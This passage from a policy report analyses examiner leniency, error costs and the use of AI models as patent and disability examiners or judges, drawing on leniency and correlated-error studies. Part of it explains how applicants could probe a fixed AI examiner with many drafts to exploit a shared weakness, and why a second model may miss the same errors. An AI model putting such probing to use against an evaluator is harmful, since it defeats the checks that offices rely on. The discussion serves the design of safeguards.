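Developers can give an AI examiner the same bias, even though it has no career to protect, by training it on the errors that come to light. The first examiner in this report's opening example decided 1,000 applications and made 100 false accepts and 60 false rejects. With *a* at 50 percent and *s* at 2 percent, 30 of the false rejects come to light and only 2 of the false accepts. A developer who studied those 32 errors would conclude that the examiner was far too strict, although most of her errors were false accepts.

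Correcting the archive before training wouldn't help much, because it would still record 98 false accepts as correct approvals and 30 false rejects as correct refusals. A perfect AI examiner would disagree with the archive in those 128 cases and score only 87 percent, so the developer might change it until it repeated the old mistakes. If the developer instead set the model's threshold to minimise the errors that come to light, they would choose the frightened official's 4 percent.

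Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, similarly concluded that applicants' feedback about human officials can make results worse when applicants and the office want different things. For AI examiners, the conclusion rests on this arithmetic and not yet on a test of a working system.

In prior authorisation, a model trained on appeals would learn only about wrong refusals, and only about the few that patients contest. If developers treated the lack of an appeal as agreement, they would label some 3.6 million unexamined Medicare Advantage refusals from 2024 as correct. A company that tuned its model to increase savings would do more damage, because every wrong refusal that a patient accepted would count as a success.

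Counting each detected false accept 25 times works better for training a model than for judging an official. One official's 50 false accepts yield about one detection a year, so the number detected is mostly luck. A single model that made 50,000 would yield about 1,000 detections, enough to estimate the total to within several percent. But the weighting assumes that detected errors are typical of the rest. Companies challenge the patents that get in their way, so a model trained on successful challenges would learn little about bad patents in fields where nobody sues. Weighting can't correct for a kind of error that is never detected, so the office would also have to check a random sample of approvals itself and add the results to the training data.

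## Putting a cost on a wrong approval

Checking approvals costs money, and whether the checks are worth paying for depends on how much harm a wrong approval does. That harm also affects how sure an examiner should be before approving an application. Under the threshold rule from the start of the report, an examiner should approve when the probability that an application qualifies is at least *A* / (*A* + *R*), where *A* is the harm from a false accept and *R* is the harm from a false reject.

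If a false accept and a false reject do equal harm, the office should approve any application with more than a 50 percent chance of qualifying. If a false accept does nine times as much harm, that threshold rises to 90 percent. Take 1,000 applications that each have an 80 percent chance of qualifying. Approving them all produces about 200 false accepts, and refusing them all produces about 800 false rejects. With equal harms, the office should approve them all. At nine to one, counting each false reject as one unit of harm, approving them does about 1,800 units and refusing them does about 800, so the office should refuse them all.

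### Mistakes that someone can undo

A wrong approval does less harm if somebody corrects it in time. Suppose a correction comes with probability *k*, prevents a share *r* of the harm, and costs *L*. The effective harm of a false accept is then:

*A*(1 − *kr*) + *kL*

The table applies this to the nine-to-one case, with *L* set at half a unit.

| Later correction | *k* | *r* | Effective harm | Threshold |
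|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | – | 9.0 | 90% |
| Usual and early | 80% | 90% | 2.9 | 74% |
| Usual but late | 80% | 20% | 8.0 | 89% |
| Early but rare | 1% | 90% | 8.9 | 90% |
| Usual, but the harm is irreversible | 80% | 0% | 9.4 | 90% |

An office can relax its approval threshold only if wrong approvals are corrected often and early. When the harm is irreversible, correcting the error only adds expense. Many harms are partly irreversible. For example, a court that strikes down a drug patent doesn't refund the patients who overpaid or help those who went without the drug.

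Correcting wrong refusals lowers *R* in the same way. An office with quick appeals and no good way to withdraw an approval should therefore be stricter at the start.

### Lemley's case for ignorance

In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the law professor Mark Lemley defended quick patent examination on the grounds that courts can correct mistakes later. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, he argued that owners license or litigate only a minority of patents, so thorough scrutiny should wait for the ones that turn out to be valuable. In terms of the formula, the average *A* is small because most patents never matter and the courts can deal with those that do. But some of Lemley's numbers were rough guesses.

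Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced the guesses with estimates from 3.9 million applications. They asked what would happen if the Patent Office doubled the time it spends on each application it decides in a year.

| Item | Effect of doubling the time | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' pay and overheads | 7.7 million more hours | –$660 million |
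| Federal lawsuits | 2,436 fewer, from 5,561 | +$491 million |
| Challenges at the Patent Office's board | 272 fewer, from 378 | +$112 million |
| Applicants' legal fees | 0.56 fewer rounds of review per application | +$301 million |

The savings add up to $904 million, so they seem to cover the cost of the extra time. Lawsuits here are patent-lawsuit pairs, so a suit over three patents counts three times. Each pair costs $234,761 on average. The savings from lawsuits and board challenges come years later, so the table shows their present value at a discount rate of 3 percent.

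The lawsuit estimate comes from the promotions that cut examiners' hours. Frakes and Wasserman found that applications an examiner decided at GS-14 later led to 1.78 times as many lawsuits as those decided at GS-7, where examiners have about twice as long. Reversing that change implies 44 percent fewer lawsuits, while Lemley had assumed 10 percent. Doubling the time would cost $660 million, so it would have to prevent about half of all the lawsuits to pay for itself through court costs alone, even before discounting. Lemley's conclusion therefore followed from the 10 percent he guessed.

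### How firm the $904 million is

Without the legal fees, the savings are $603 million, which is less than the cost. The figure of 0.56 rounds comes from applications with fewer than three office actions, and it seems to conflict with Lemley and Sampat's finding that veteran examiners more often grant a patent at the first reading. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* would "heavily discount" this saving.

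The lawsuit figure is also uncertain. The saving before discounting could be from $332 million to $882 million, depending on how far cases go before they end. It reaches $2.3 billion under the highest assumption about how much money is at stake in each case. The cost is uncertain too. According to Jotwell, $660 million is plausible but may be too low, given that the office already spends nearly $3 billion a year on patents, and the office may not be able to hire enough good examiners.

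A more basic problem is that the sum leaves out false rejects. It counts every avoided lawsuit as a saving, including suits by owners of valid patents, so an office that granted no patents would appear to save the most. IPWatchdog, a website that generally sides with patent owners, makes this point by asking why its opponents don't "just get rid of patents entirely". The sum also leaves out most of the harm from invalid patents, such as higher prices and blocked research.

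Either omission could change the result. Doubling the time would mean about 80,000 fewer patents a year. If one in ten of those would have been valid, losing an average of about $30,000 on each would cancel the net saving of $244 million. But if each of the other 72,000 would have caused $3,400 of harm that the table leaves out, that would restore the saving.

The best evidence on the quality of the extra patents that examiners grant after promotion comes from 172,103 US patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan. The patents an examiner granted at GS-14 had a success rate abroad 7 points lower than those the same examiner granted at GS-7. Suppose the extra patents account for that whole difference and make up 28 percent of a GS-14 examiner's grants, the most that the promotion estimates allow. Their success rate abroad would then be about 25 points below that of the examiner's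 other patents, which would make them worse on average but hardly all invalid.

Frakes and Wasserman base their estimate on how often people fought over patents that had received more or less examination time. Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, doubts that more time would help much. He says that preparing an application and arguing for it costs $10,000 to $20,000, while a challenger may spend $1 million or more attacking the patent, so doubling the spending on the application won't make patents safe. He is right that examiners would still miss things, but the estimate doesn't assume a perfect search.

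Another question raised on Quinn's site is what "invalid" means when courts keep changing the test. A patent that was valid under the law when it was granted may be ruled invalid years later, and no extra search could have prevented that.

*What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) found that, during examination, drug patents that later survived in court looked much like those that courts struck down. Examiners and applicants often cut and pasted their arguments from one file to the next, and extra hours alone may not cure that habit. But the drug patents that ended up in court already looked clearly different from other drug patents during examination. This weakens Lemley's argument, because the office can identify which patents matter without waiting for a lawsuit. It could give more time to only those applications.

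An AI examiner would change the cost of extra scrutiny, on which Lemley's argument depends. Doubling human examiners' hours costs about $1,500 per application. If a model could add equally useful scrutiny for $50, covering 430,000 applications would cost about $22 million, and even Lemley's 10 percent reduction in lawsuits would save several times that. But the promotion evidence covers only human hours, so it can't show whether a model's extra searching would prevent any lawsuits.

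### Drug patents, where the courts do step in

Drugs are a good test of Lemley's view because many of their patents end up in court. Makers usually patent a drug's active ingredient first and then file secondary patents on features such as how patients take it. A company that wants to sell a generic copy must either challenge these patents or wait for the last one to expire.

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, found that right after a promotion cut an examiner's hours per application, the share of the examiner's new secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. When the U.S. Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010, that share rose by 9 points. The second result is useful because the extra time did not come from a change in promotion or supervision. However, there was no comparison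 group, so other changes around 2010 could also explain the rise. Neither change in hours had a detectable effect on active-ingredient patents, which are easier to search.

A 2022 revision of the study estimates that spending 50 percent more time on the roughly 23,000 secondary applications that arrive each year would cost about $20 million and save $32 million in litigation, though the saving could be as low as $4 million. The first version put the saving at $44 million.

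Lower drug prices matter far more. With fewer secondary patents, the last patent on an average drug would expire 162 days sooner. But generic companies' court challenges would have achieved 68 percent of that reduction anyway, leaving 52 days. Over the 119 drugs approved in a typical year, this adds up to about 17 years of earlier competition, worth $3.9 billion to buyers.

Lemley was largely right about the courts here. If they undo 68 percent of the harm, a wrong approval that would have done nine units of harm does about three, before legal costs. But that remaining harm is large enough that extra examination still seems well worth it for buyers.

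It is less clear whether the change benefits society overall, because almost all of the $3.9 billion would otherwise have gone to drug makers. The gain from more people getting the drugs is only about $90 million. Lower profits could also discourage research. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the change might prevent between 0.15 and 1.1 new drugs, depending on how strongly companies respond. If 1.1 drugs are lost, each would have to be worth more than about $3.5 billion for the loss to outweigh the buyers' gain. If lower prices are counted as a transfer from drug makers to buyers, the net gain is about $102 million, and losing 1.1 drugs would cancel it if each were worth about $93 million.

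### Fewer ways to challenge a patent

The Patent Office has made it harder to correct a wrong approval later. In 2025 its leadership began turning away many challenges for discretionary reasons, without judging whether the patent was valid. The law firm Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later* reports that the share of challenges the office agreed to hear fell from 68 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 38 percent in the first part of 2026. Companies filed 1,361 challenges in fiscal year 2025 but only 355 in the next nine months.

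The office has since relaxed a little. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026), a memo from the office's director and general counsel, reports that discretionary refusals fell from about 60 percent of petitions in June 2025 to 15 percent in September 2026. Since 16 November, the board's judges have again decided whether a challenge is strong enough to hear, but only after the director has had the chance to reject it. The lower refusal rate also doesn't count the challenges that companies have stopped filing.

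A proposed rule would make some of the limits permanent. It would bar a board challenge if an earlier one had failed or a trial was likely to finish first, except in extraordinary circumstances. Challengers would also have to give up similar arguments elsewhere. The office sent the final text for White House review in July 2026, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO’s Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*. In October, supporters were still urging the government to finish the rule (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*).

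*Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), from C4IP, an advocacy group that backs the rule, argues that the rule would mainly stop duplicate challenges. More than half of petitions challenge a patent that also faces another petition, and defending against one through a hearing typically costs $350,000. If the rule stopped only repeat challenges, it would lower *L* and barely change *k*. But it would also block a new challenger with better evidence.

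These limits make a cost-benefit calculation misleading if it counts only legal costs, because it then treats a challenge that nobody can bring as money saved. If the board hears 38 percent of about 475 petitions a year, it hears about 180 cases, less than half the number in Frakes and Wasserman's calculation. The saving of $112 million would shrink to roughly $53 million, and more examination would look less worthwhile. Yet invalid patents would survive longer and do more harm, so the case for careful examination would be stronger.

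Some challengers have switched to reexamination, in which the office looks at a patent again but the challenger has little say after the first request. Manatt cites 315 requests in the second quarter of 2026, up 160 percent on a year earlier. Law360's *As IPRs Wane, Patent Reexam Route Offers Promise And Peril* reports that the office is granting a smaller share of requests. Meanwhile, examiners have to get through more applications. Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls* reports that questions arose at a Senate hearing on the backlog about whether the office had sacrificed quality for speed. Lemley's defence of quick examination holds only if the later checks remain available.

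### What errors cost in disability

Someone wrongly awarded disability benefits collects about $231,000 over 15 years at the average 2021 benefit of $1,282 a month, excluding health cover and increases for inflation. The threshold depends heavily on whose losses are included.

A false accept costs the programme's budget $231,000, and a false reject costs it nothing. *R* is therefore zero and the formula gives a threshold of 100 percent, so an office that considered only its budget would refuse everyone it could.

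An office might instead consider a dollar paid to the wrong person as bad as a dollar that fails to reach the right one. Each error then costs $231,000, and the threshold is 50 percent.

An economist would say that a wrong award mostly moves money from taxpayers to the claimant, and that society's loss is the work the claimant stops doing. Hoynes and colleagues estimated that an award lowers employment by 22 percentage points among borderline applicants. If the people who stop working would each have earned $20,000 a year, the average loss per award is $4,400 a year, or $66,000 over 15 years. The loss would be larger for applicants who clearly fail the standard, since more of them could work.

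A wrong refusal also leaves money with taxpayers, but denies it to someone who can't earn a living. If a dollar is worth twice as much to that person as to a taxpayer, the net harm is again $231,000. The threshold is then 66 / (66 + 231), or 22 percent.

Neither error is easy to undo. A claimant who wins on appeal can get back pay, but appeals take nearly two years on average, and by then the claimant may have lost a home or become much sicker. The agency reviews people on benefits from time to time, but before it can stop paying, it generally has to show that their health has improved, which is hard to do for someone who was never disabled.

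### Applicants who try again

A refused applicant can often apply again and needs only one approval. If an unqualified applicant has a 5 percent chance of approval on each independent try, the chance of at least one approval in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the office would have to cut its error rate per try to about 0.5 percent.

Repeat applicants are also a weaker group than first-time ones, because most qualified applicants were approved the first time. In the report's opening example, the first examiner approved 540 of the 600 good applications and 100 of the 400 bad ones. If all 360 rejected applicants reapply to a new examiner who approves good and bad applications at the same rates, the second round approves 54 good applications and 75 bad ones. That makes 58 percent of second-round approvals wrong, compared with 16 percent in the first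 round. A second try is worthwhile only if a false reject does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a false accept, which may well be true of disability claims but is harder to argue for patents.

After a final rejection, patent applicants can pay for further examination or file a continuation, which is a new application based on the same original description. These tries are far from independent because they usually go back to the same examiner. Drug makers come closer to ten separate tries by filing on many features of one drug, since a patent on any one feature can keep a generic competitor out. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that preparing, pursuing and maintaining one secondary drug patent costs $27,251, so ten cost about $273,000. One extra day without competition on a typical drug of this kind costs buyers about $1 million.

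These applications are also linked. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* found that many of the invalidated patents shared an owner, an examiner and an attorney. When errors are linked, the chance that at least one of ten bad applications is approved is below 40 percent, but if one is approved, others tend to be approved too, and a challenger has to defeat them all.

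If an AI examiner always gives the same file the same answer, submitting an unchanged application ten times doesn't raise the chance of a false accept above 5 percent. But if the applicant can revise the file and the model stays fixed, each refusal shows what to change. An applicant with access to the model, or to a commercial one that behaves like it, could test drafts before filing, and the office would see only the one that passed. If 100 drafts each had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one passing would be 99.4 percent. Real drafts resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but an applicant who can see the scores can use them to guide revisions instead of guessing at random.

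Much revision is legitimate. An inventor should narrow a claim that is too broad, and a claimant should add a missing hospital record. The danger is rewording that raises the score without changing the invention or the illness. A lawyer who discovers one human examiner's weakness can use it only when that examiner gets the file. But a weakness in a single model is a shared error, one that recurs in every similar case, so every applicant who hears about it can use it.

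The office could keep each refused version on file and count the refusal as evidence against the revised one. In the example above, 60 percent of first-time applicants qualify but only 17 percent of those who reapply do, so a revised application should need stronger support to reach the same threshold. The office could also have a different model or a person review revised applications. This wouldn't catch drafts that applicants test in private, so the office would have to send some first-time applications to that second reviewer too.

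## How lenient AI models are as examiners

An office needs to know how readily a model approves applications before letting it decide them, and the same is true of any second model used to check the first. The Patent Office uses AI to help its examiners rather than to make decisions (the next section covers such tools), so the evidence on leniency comes from simulated examiners and from AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. In these studies, leniency varied with the model, the wording of its instructions and the type of case.

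### A simulated patent office

In a real office, nobody learns how a different examiner would have decided the same application. *The Patent Lottery* compared examiners directly by having 14 AI examiners decide the same 100 patent applications, for a total of 1,400 decisions. Human examiners had rejected all 100 applications and the applicants had appealed to the Patent Office's board, so the study also had the board's ruling on each one.

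All 14 examiners ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B. Their instructions differed mainly in five settings, each a number from 0 to 1: strictness, how broadly to read the claims, how much evidence to demand before combining earlier documents, seniority and specialisation. There were seven profiles, each with two slightly different examiners. Every examiner worked through the same eight steps and then granted the patent, asked for amendments or rejected the application. Grants and requests for amendments both counted as favourable. The last two columns of the table come from a later test on 50 of the cases, in which the researchers added a passage about oversight to the instructions.

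| Profile | Distinctive settings | Favourable, 100 cases | Favourable, 50 cases | Same, with oversight passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient advocate | Low strictness, several others changed | 99.5% | 100% | 97% |
| Senior examiner | High seniority | 48.0% | 54% | 36% |
| Easy combiner | Combines earlier documents readily | 45.5% | 53% | 40% |
| Broad interpreter | Reads claims broadly | 43.0% | 53% | 32% |
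| Domain specialist | High specialisation | 40.0% | 48% | 28% |
| Strict gatekeeper | High strictness | 8.0% | 13% | 6% |
| Veteran strict | High strictness, several others changed | 7.0% | 9% | 4% |

With every setting at its midpoint, the favourable rate was 41.6 percent. Raising strictness alone from 0.50 to 0.85 cut the rate by 33.6 percentage points, while none of the other four settings changed it by more than 6.4 points. The lenient advocate almost never rejected an application, but it granted only 38.5 percent of them outright.

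### How much the prompts decided

The researchers wrote the direction of the strictness effect into the prompts, so these numbers are weaker evidence about patent examination than they seem. They told examiners with a strictness of 0.7 or more that "rejection serves the public interest" when evidence is ambiguous, and examiners with 0.4 or less that "the benefit of the doubt favors the applicant". *The Patent Lottery* acknowledges that the fall in approvals only confirms that the model follows instructions, but treats the size of the fall as a finding, even though the size also depends on the wording. The prompts included no such rule for claim breadth, seniority or specialisation, so it isn't surprising that these mattered less.

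The AI examiner given a rule to combine earlier documents readily was 3.9 points more favourable than the baseline, although the rule should have led it to find more inventions obvious and reject more of them. The difference is small enough to be chance, but an office can't assume that an instruction will change approvals as intended.

The study also concludes that high strictness alone can produce rejections, but that a lenient outcome needs several lenient settings at once. The experiment didn't test the claim about leniency, because no profile combined low strictness with midpoint values for everything else. So the lenient advocate's 99.5 percent could come entirely from the sentence about the benefit of the doubt.

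The model was 6.4 points more favourable when it acted as a senior examiner, although no rule required this. Frakes and Wasserman found that real examiners also became more favourable after promotion. But the prompt described the time pressure on senior examiners, and the model may have learned the link between seniority and leniency from published research.

The researchers deliberately included extra cases in which the board had fully or partly overturned the human examiner. Such cases made up 54 of the 100, and obviousness was an issue in 90. The baseline favourable rate of 41.6 percent therefore cannot be used to predict how often the model would approve ordinary applications. Comparisons between profiles are more reliable because they all decided the same cases, but the gaps may be wider for disputed applications than for routine ones.

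In 99 of the 100 cases, at least one of the 14 examiners reached the same result as the board. *The Patent Lottery* acknowledges that a varied enough group of examiners will always include one that agrees with the board. For example, one examiner that approved everything and another that rejected everything would together have matched the board in all 100 cases without reading any of the files. The two lenient advocates made 199 favourable decisions out of 200, so every case received a favourable decision from at least one of them, which guaranteed a match whenever the board's result was favourable.

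The AI examiners barely favoured the applicants who had won their appeals. Their decisions were favourable 43 percent of the time when the board had reversed the rejection and 39 percent when it had upheld it. Changing the settings produced huge differences in leniency, but as a group the examiners showed little skill. However, these were hard cases, and the board sometimes reverses a rejection because the original examiner argued it badly, not because the invention deserves a patent. The AI examiners also received the relevant earlier patents from the case record, so the experiment didn't test their ability to search for them.

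### The same instructions on other models

The researchers repeated the experiment with five other models on the 50-case sample. On every model, the lenient advocate had the highest favourable rate and the two strict profiles had the lowest, but leniency under the same settings varied widely. The lenient advocate granted 9 percent of applications outright on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and 57 percent on DeepSeek-V3. An office that changed its model but kept its instructions could unintentionally change its grant rate.

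Under the oversight passage, a senior examiner had to sign each approval, and random audits would record any missed ground for rejection as a permanent defect. Appeals could correct a wrong rejection, but a wrong approval would count against the examiner. With this passage included, the average favourable rate of the four moderate profiles fell from 52 to 34 percent. The rates of the lenient and strict profiles changed by only 3 to 7 points, and those of the strict profiles were already too low to fall much.

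Nobody audited these AI examiners and they had no careers to protect, so only the wording of the passage could have influenced them. It made approval the riskier choice, the reverse of the one-sided review in Prendergast's model, and the examiners approved less, as his theory would predict for people. The researchers didn't try a passage that made rejection riskier or check whether the extra rejections were right. Still, a few sentences about consequences lowered the moderate profiles' approval rate by 18 points, so an office would have to control edits to its prompt as carefully as changes to its legal guidance.

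A single model with fixed instructions can also give different decisions on the same case. In a smaller test, 14 examiners with nearly identical settings split on all ten cases they decided. Their individual favourable rates ranged from 0 to 40 percent, about the spread that chance would produce with ten cases each. Even with one model, outcomes would therefore still depend partly on chance unless the office removed the randomness from the model's answers or used the majority decision from several runs.

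Two further models graded all 1,400 decisions against a checklist to check the examiners' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 98 percent of them legally coherent, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged only 70 percent coherent. Sonnet passed 392 decisions that GPT failed, and GPT passed just 4 that Sonnet failed. The two models behaved almost exactly like a lenient and a strict official who rank cases in the same order, which is the monotonicity condition that leniency designs rely on. No patent professional has yet checked which model's grades were more accurate.

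### Sixty ways to set up a judge

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 designs for an AI judge, combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering). Each judge received 600 difficult questions, each with an AI-written answer and the verified answer, and decided whether the AI-written answer was correct. The judges were right 96.5 percent of the time on average, with individual designs ranging from 92.7 to 98.3 percent.

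The judges had an answer key, which a patent examiner does not, so their job was much easier. The figures may also overstate the judges' accuracy. For 553 of the 600 questions, the researchers counted a verdict as correct if at least 90 percent of the judge designs gave it, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made would count as a right answer.

The designs differed more in the kind of error they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure this as "leniency", the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts. Leniency in this sense isn't the same as a tendency to approve, because it also depends on how many false rejects the judge makes. The table gives the number of each kind of error, calculated from their totals.

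| Design | Verdicts | Errors | False-accept share | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3,600 | 214 | 97.2% | 208 | 6 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 3,600 | 74 | 43.2% | 32 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,600 | 158 | 41.1% | 65 | 93 |
| Basic prompt | 12,000 | 406 | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Most detailed prompt | 12,000 | 475 | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |
| Default reasoning effort | 18,000 | 623 | 69.2% | 431 | 192 |
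| Low reasoning effort | 18,000 | 644 | 66.9% | 431 | 213 |

GPT-5.6 Terra made twice as many false accepts as gpt-oss 120b, even though its false-accept share is slightly lower, so an office that chose between them by this share alone would pick the worse model.

The choice of model mattered most, with false-accept shares differing by up to 56 points between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been generous because another Gemini model had written the answers. A prompt with fuller instructions and more examples made nine of the ten models stricter. It prevented 81 false accepts but added 150 false rejects, so it mainly raised the threshold for acceptance rather than improving the models' judgment. It would be worth using only if a false accept did nearly twice as much harm as a false reject.

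Vaugrante and Hagendorff also counted how often a verdict switched when they changed one part of the design. Changing the model switched 4.1 percent of all verdicts, but 36.5 percent of verdicts on the 47 questions that most divided the judges. For a borderline applicant, the choice of model could matter as much as the choice of examiner does now.

### Less reasoning and less time

Lowering an AI judge's reasoning effort is this experiment's closest equivalent to giving a human examiner fewer hours. Halving human examiners' hours raised the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points. Cutting the AI judges' effort from the default level to low did not change the number of false accepts and added 21 false rejects in 18,000 verdicts, which was not a statistically significant difference.

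This is encouraging, but hurried patent examiners are lenient because they have less time to search for earlier patents and write rejections, and the experiment didn't recreate those conditions. The judges already had the decisive evidence, and "incorrect" took no longer to write than "correct". A fair comparison would limit an AI examiner's search time and require it to give reasons for each rejection, then count how many more applications it approved.

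Individual models also changed in ways that the averages don't show. At low effort, false accepts by Qwen 3.8 27B fell from 38 to 28 while its false rejects rose from 11 to 28. False accepts by Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 34 to 44. Across all the models, changing the effort switched 13.5 percent of verdicts on the most divisive questions, though some of those might have switched on a rerun at the same effort. An office that cut computation to save money could therefore approve different people even if its approval rate stayed the same.

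### Why consistency isn't accuracy

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why an office can't check its model's consistency instead of establishing the right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists, deciding whether each answer contained each point. Zhu had built the answers, and so knew the right verdicts exactly.

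A common measure of consistency, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient or KR-20, shows whether answers that earn some points on a test also tend to earn the others:

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*) / *s*²)

Here *K* is the number of checklist points, *pⱼ* is the share of answers that the judge credits with point *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not use the right answers. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for a perfect marker, although the judge got 4.7 percent of its verdicts wrong.

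In simulations, Zhu kept the error rate at that level and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Judges with error rates of 10 and 20 percent could also get almost the same coefficient if they marked different sets of answers. A high coefficient may therefore mean only that the office's test files included some very strong and some very weak applications.

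When checked against verified answers, the judge credited 10.4 percent of the points that were missing but overlooked only 0.1 percent of those that were present, a difference the coefficient didn't show. In one answer about refrigerators, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. An office would need this kind of detail to know which instructions to rewrite. It can measure false-accept and false-reject rates separately only by comparing decisions with answers it has verified independently.

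Almost all of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors in Zhu's test were false accepts, compared with 59 percent of its errors when Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested the same model. Zhu studied only one model on artificial answers, so neither figure would apply to patents or disability claims. But the difference suggests that an office would have to measure a model's leniency on its own files rather than rely on someone else's benchmark.

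### One mistake made every time

Even a correct false-accept rate doesn't show whether mistakes are scattered or concentrated on one flaw, and people and models can differ in this. Suppose an office receives 10,000 bad applications, 500 of which have the same flaw. If a hundred officials each wrongly accept 5 percent of the applications they review, and their mistakes are unrelated, they approve 500 bad applications, only about 25 of which have that flaw. A model that always misses the flaw but catches everything else also approves 500, all of which have the flaw.

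If another 1,500 people react by filing applications with the same flaw, the officials wrongly approve about 75 and the model approves all 1,500. As the previous section described, repeated attempts could help applicants find such a weakness. One advantage of a shared error is that a single repair to the model can stop it everywhere, once somebody has noticed it.

*The Patent Lottery* describes a business-method application whose rejection the board had upheld because the law doesn't allow patents on that kind of subject matter. None of the 14 AI examiners rejected it, not even the four strict ones. Eligibility was an issue in 29 of the 100 cases, but the examiners raised it in only one. The eight steps didn't include a separate check for eligibility, and a stricter setting couldn't make up for how rarely the examiners considered it.

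### Whether a second model would catch it

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily be more independent checkers.

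The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but voting couldn't identify which model was right.

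Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel really provides. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number of votes is:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

When nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. People also shared errors in this test, but fewer. Human panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, though Kohli had to estimate this from pooled answers.

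Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all gave wrong answers to 5.2 percent of the maths problems, more than twice the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. No vote among the models could produce the right answer on those problems. The figure rests on only 17 problems, though, and errors in the answer key would produce the same result. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises that possibility for science questions that several models confidently got wrong, but its sample of 46 questions was too small to determine whether the answer key was at fault.

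For a checker, what matters most is how often both models accept something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this using the models' false-accept rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation *ρ* between their errors:

both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 5 percent of 10,000 bad applications, and the office approves only applications that both accept. If the models' errors are independent, 25 bad applications get through. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' answers, 144 get through. That is far fewer than the 500 one model would accept, but nearly six times what the office would expect if it assumed independence.

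Their tests used 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. On three of the sets of statements, 8 to 37 percent of the statements that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. This was partly because the models said "yes" too readily at their normal thresholds, where pairs jointly accepted 30 percent of false statements. Requiring more confidence before a "yes" cut this to 13 percent. Choosing models from different families helped much less. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixing families made the models' errors less correlated, but the rate at which both models accepted a false statement fell by less than a percentage point with one method and rose slightly with another.

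Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A patent office can ask two models whether an earlier patent discloses a certain part, and separately whether it doesn't. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must both be wrong about the same one. The test doesn't catch models that both get both questions wrong, so it can prove that shared errors exist but not that they are rare.

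### When examiners no longer differ

Replacing many examiners with one model would remove the variation between examiners that made research on leniency possible. It would also remove a warning sign of errors, because there would be no gap in approval rates between examiners, however many errors the model made.

An office could restore some variation by assigning files at random to two or more models. If one model approved 60 percent of applications and the other 65 percent, they would disagree on at least 5 percent, and reviewers could concentrate on those. But if both wrongly approved the same 10 percent, comparing them would reveal none of those errors. To find them, the office needs decisions that don't depend on the models. It can collect these most easily before it switches to AI, while human examiners still receive files at random and decide them without seeing a model's answer.

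## Officials who decide with AI assistance

Patent examiners and disability judges still make approval decisions themselves. But AI now finds some of the documents that examiners read, and software has checked drafts of disability decisions. How much an official's own judgement counts depends on which parts of the work the software does and how easily the official can disagree with it.

### What the Patent Office uses

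Patent examiners have had an AI search tool since at least 2022. It searches for related documents using the text of the application, so examiners don't have to guess the right keywords. Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025) reports that examiners used AI search almost 850,000 times between March 2024 and February 2025. That is about 95 uses per examiner, or roughly two for each application the office decides.

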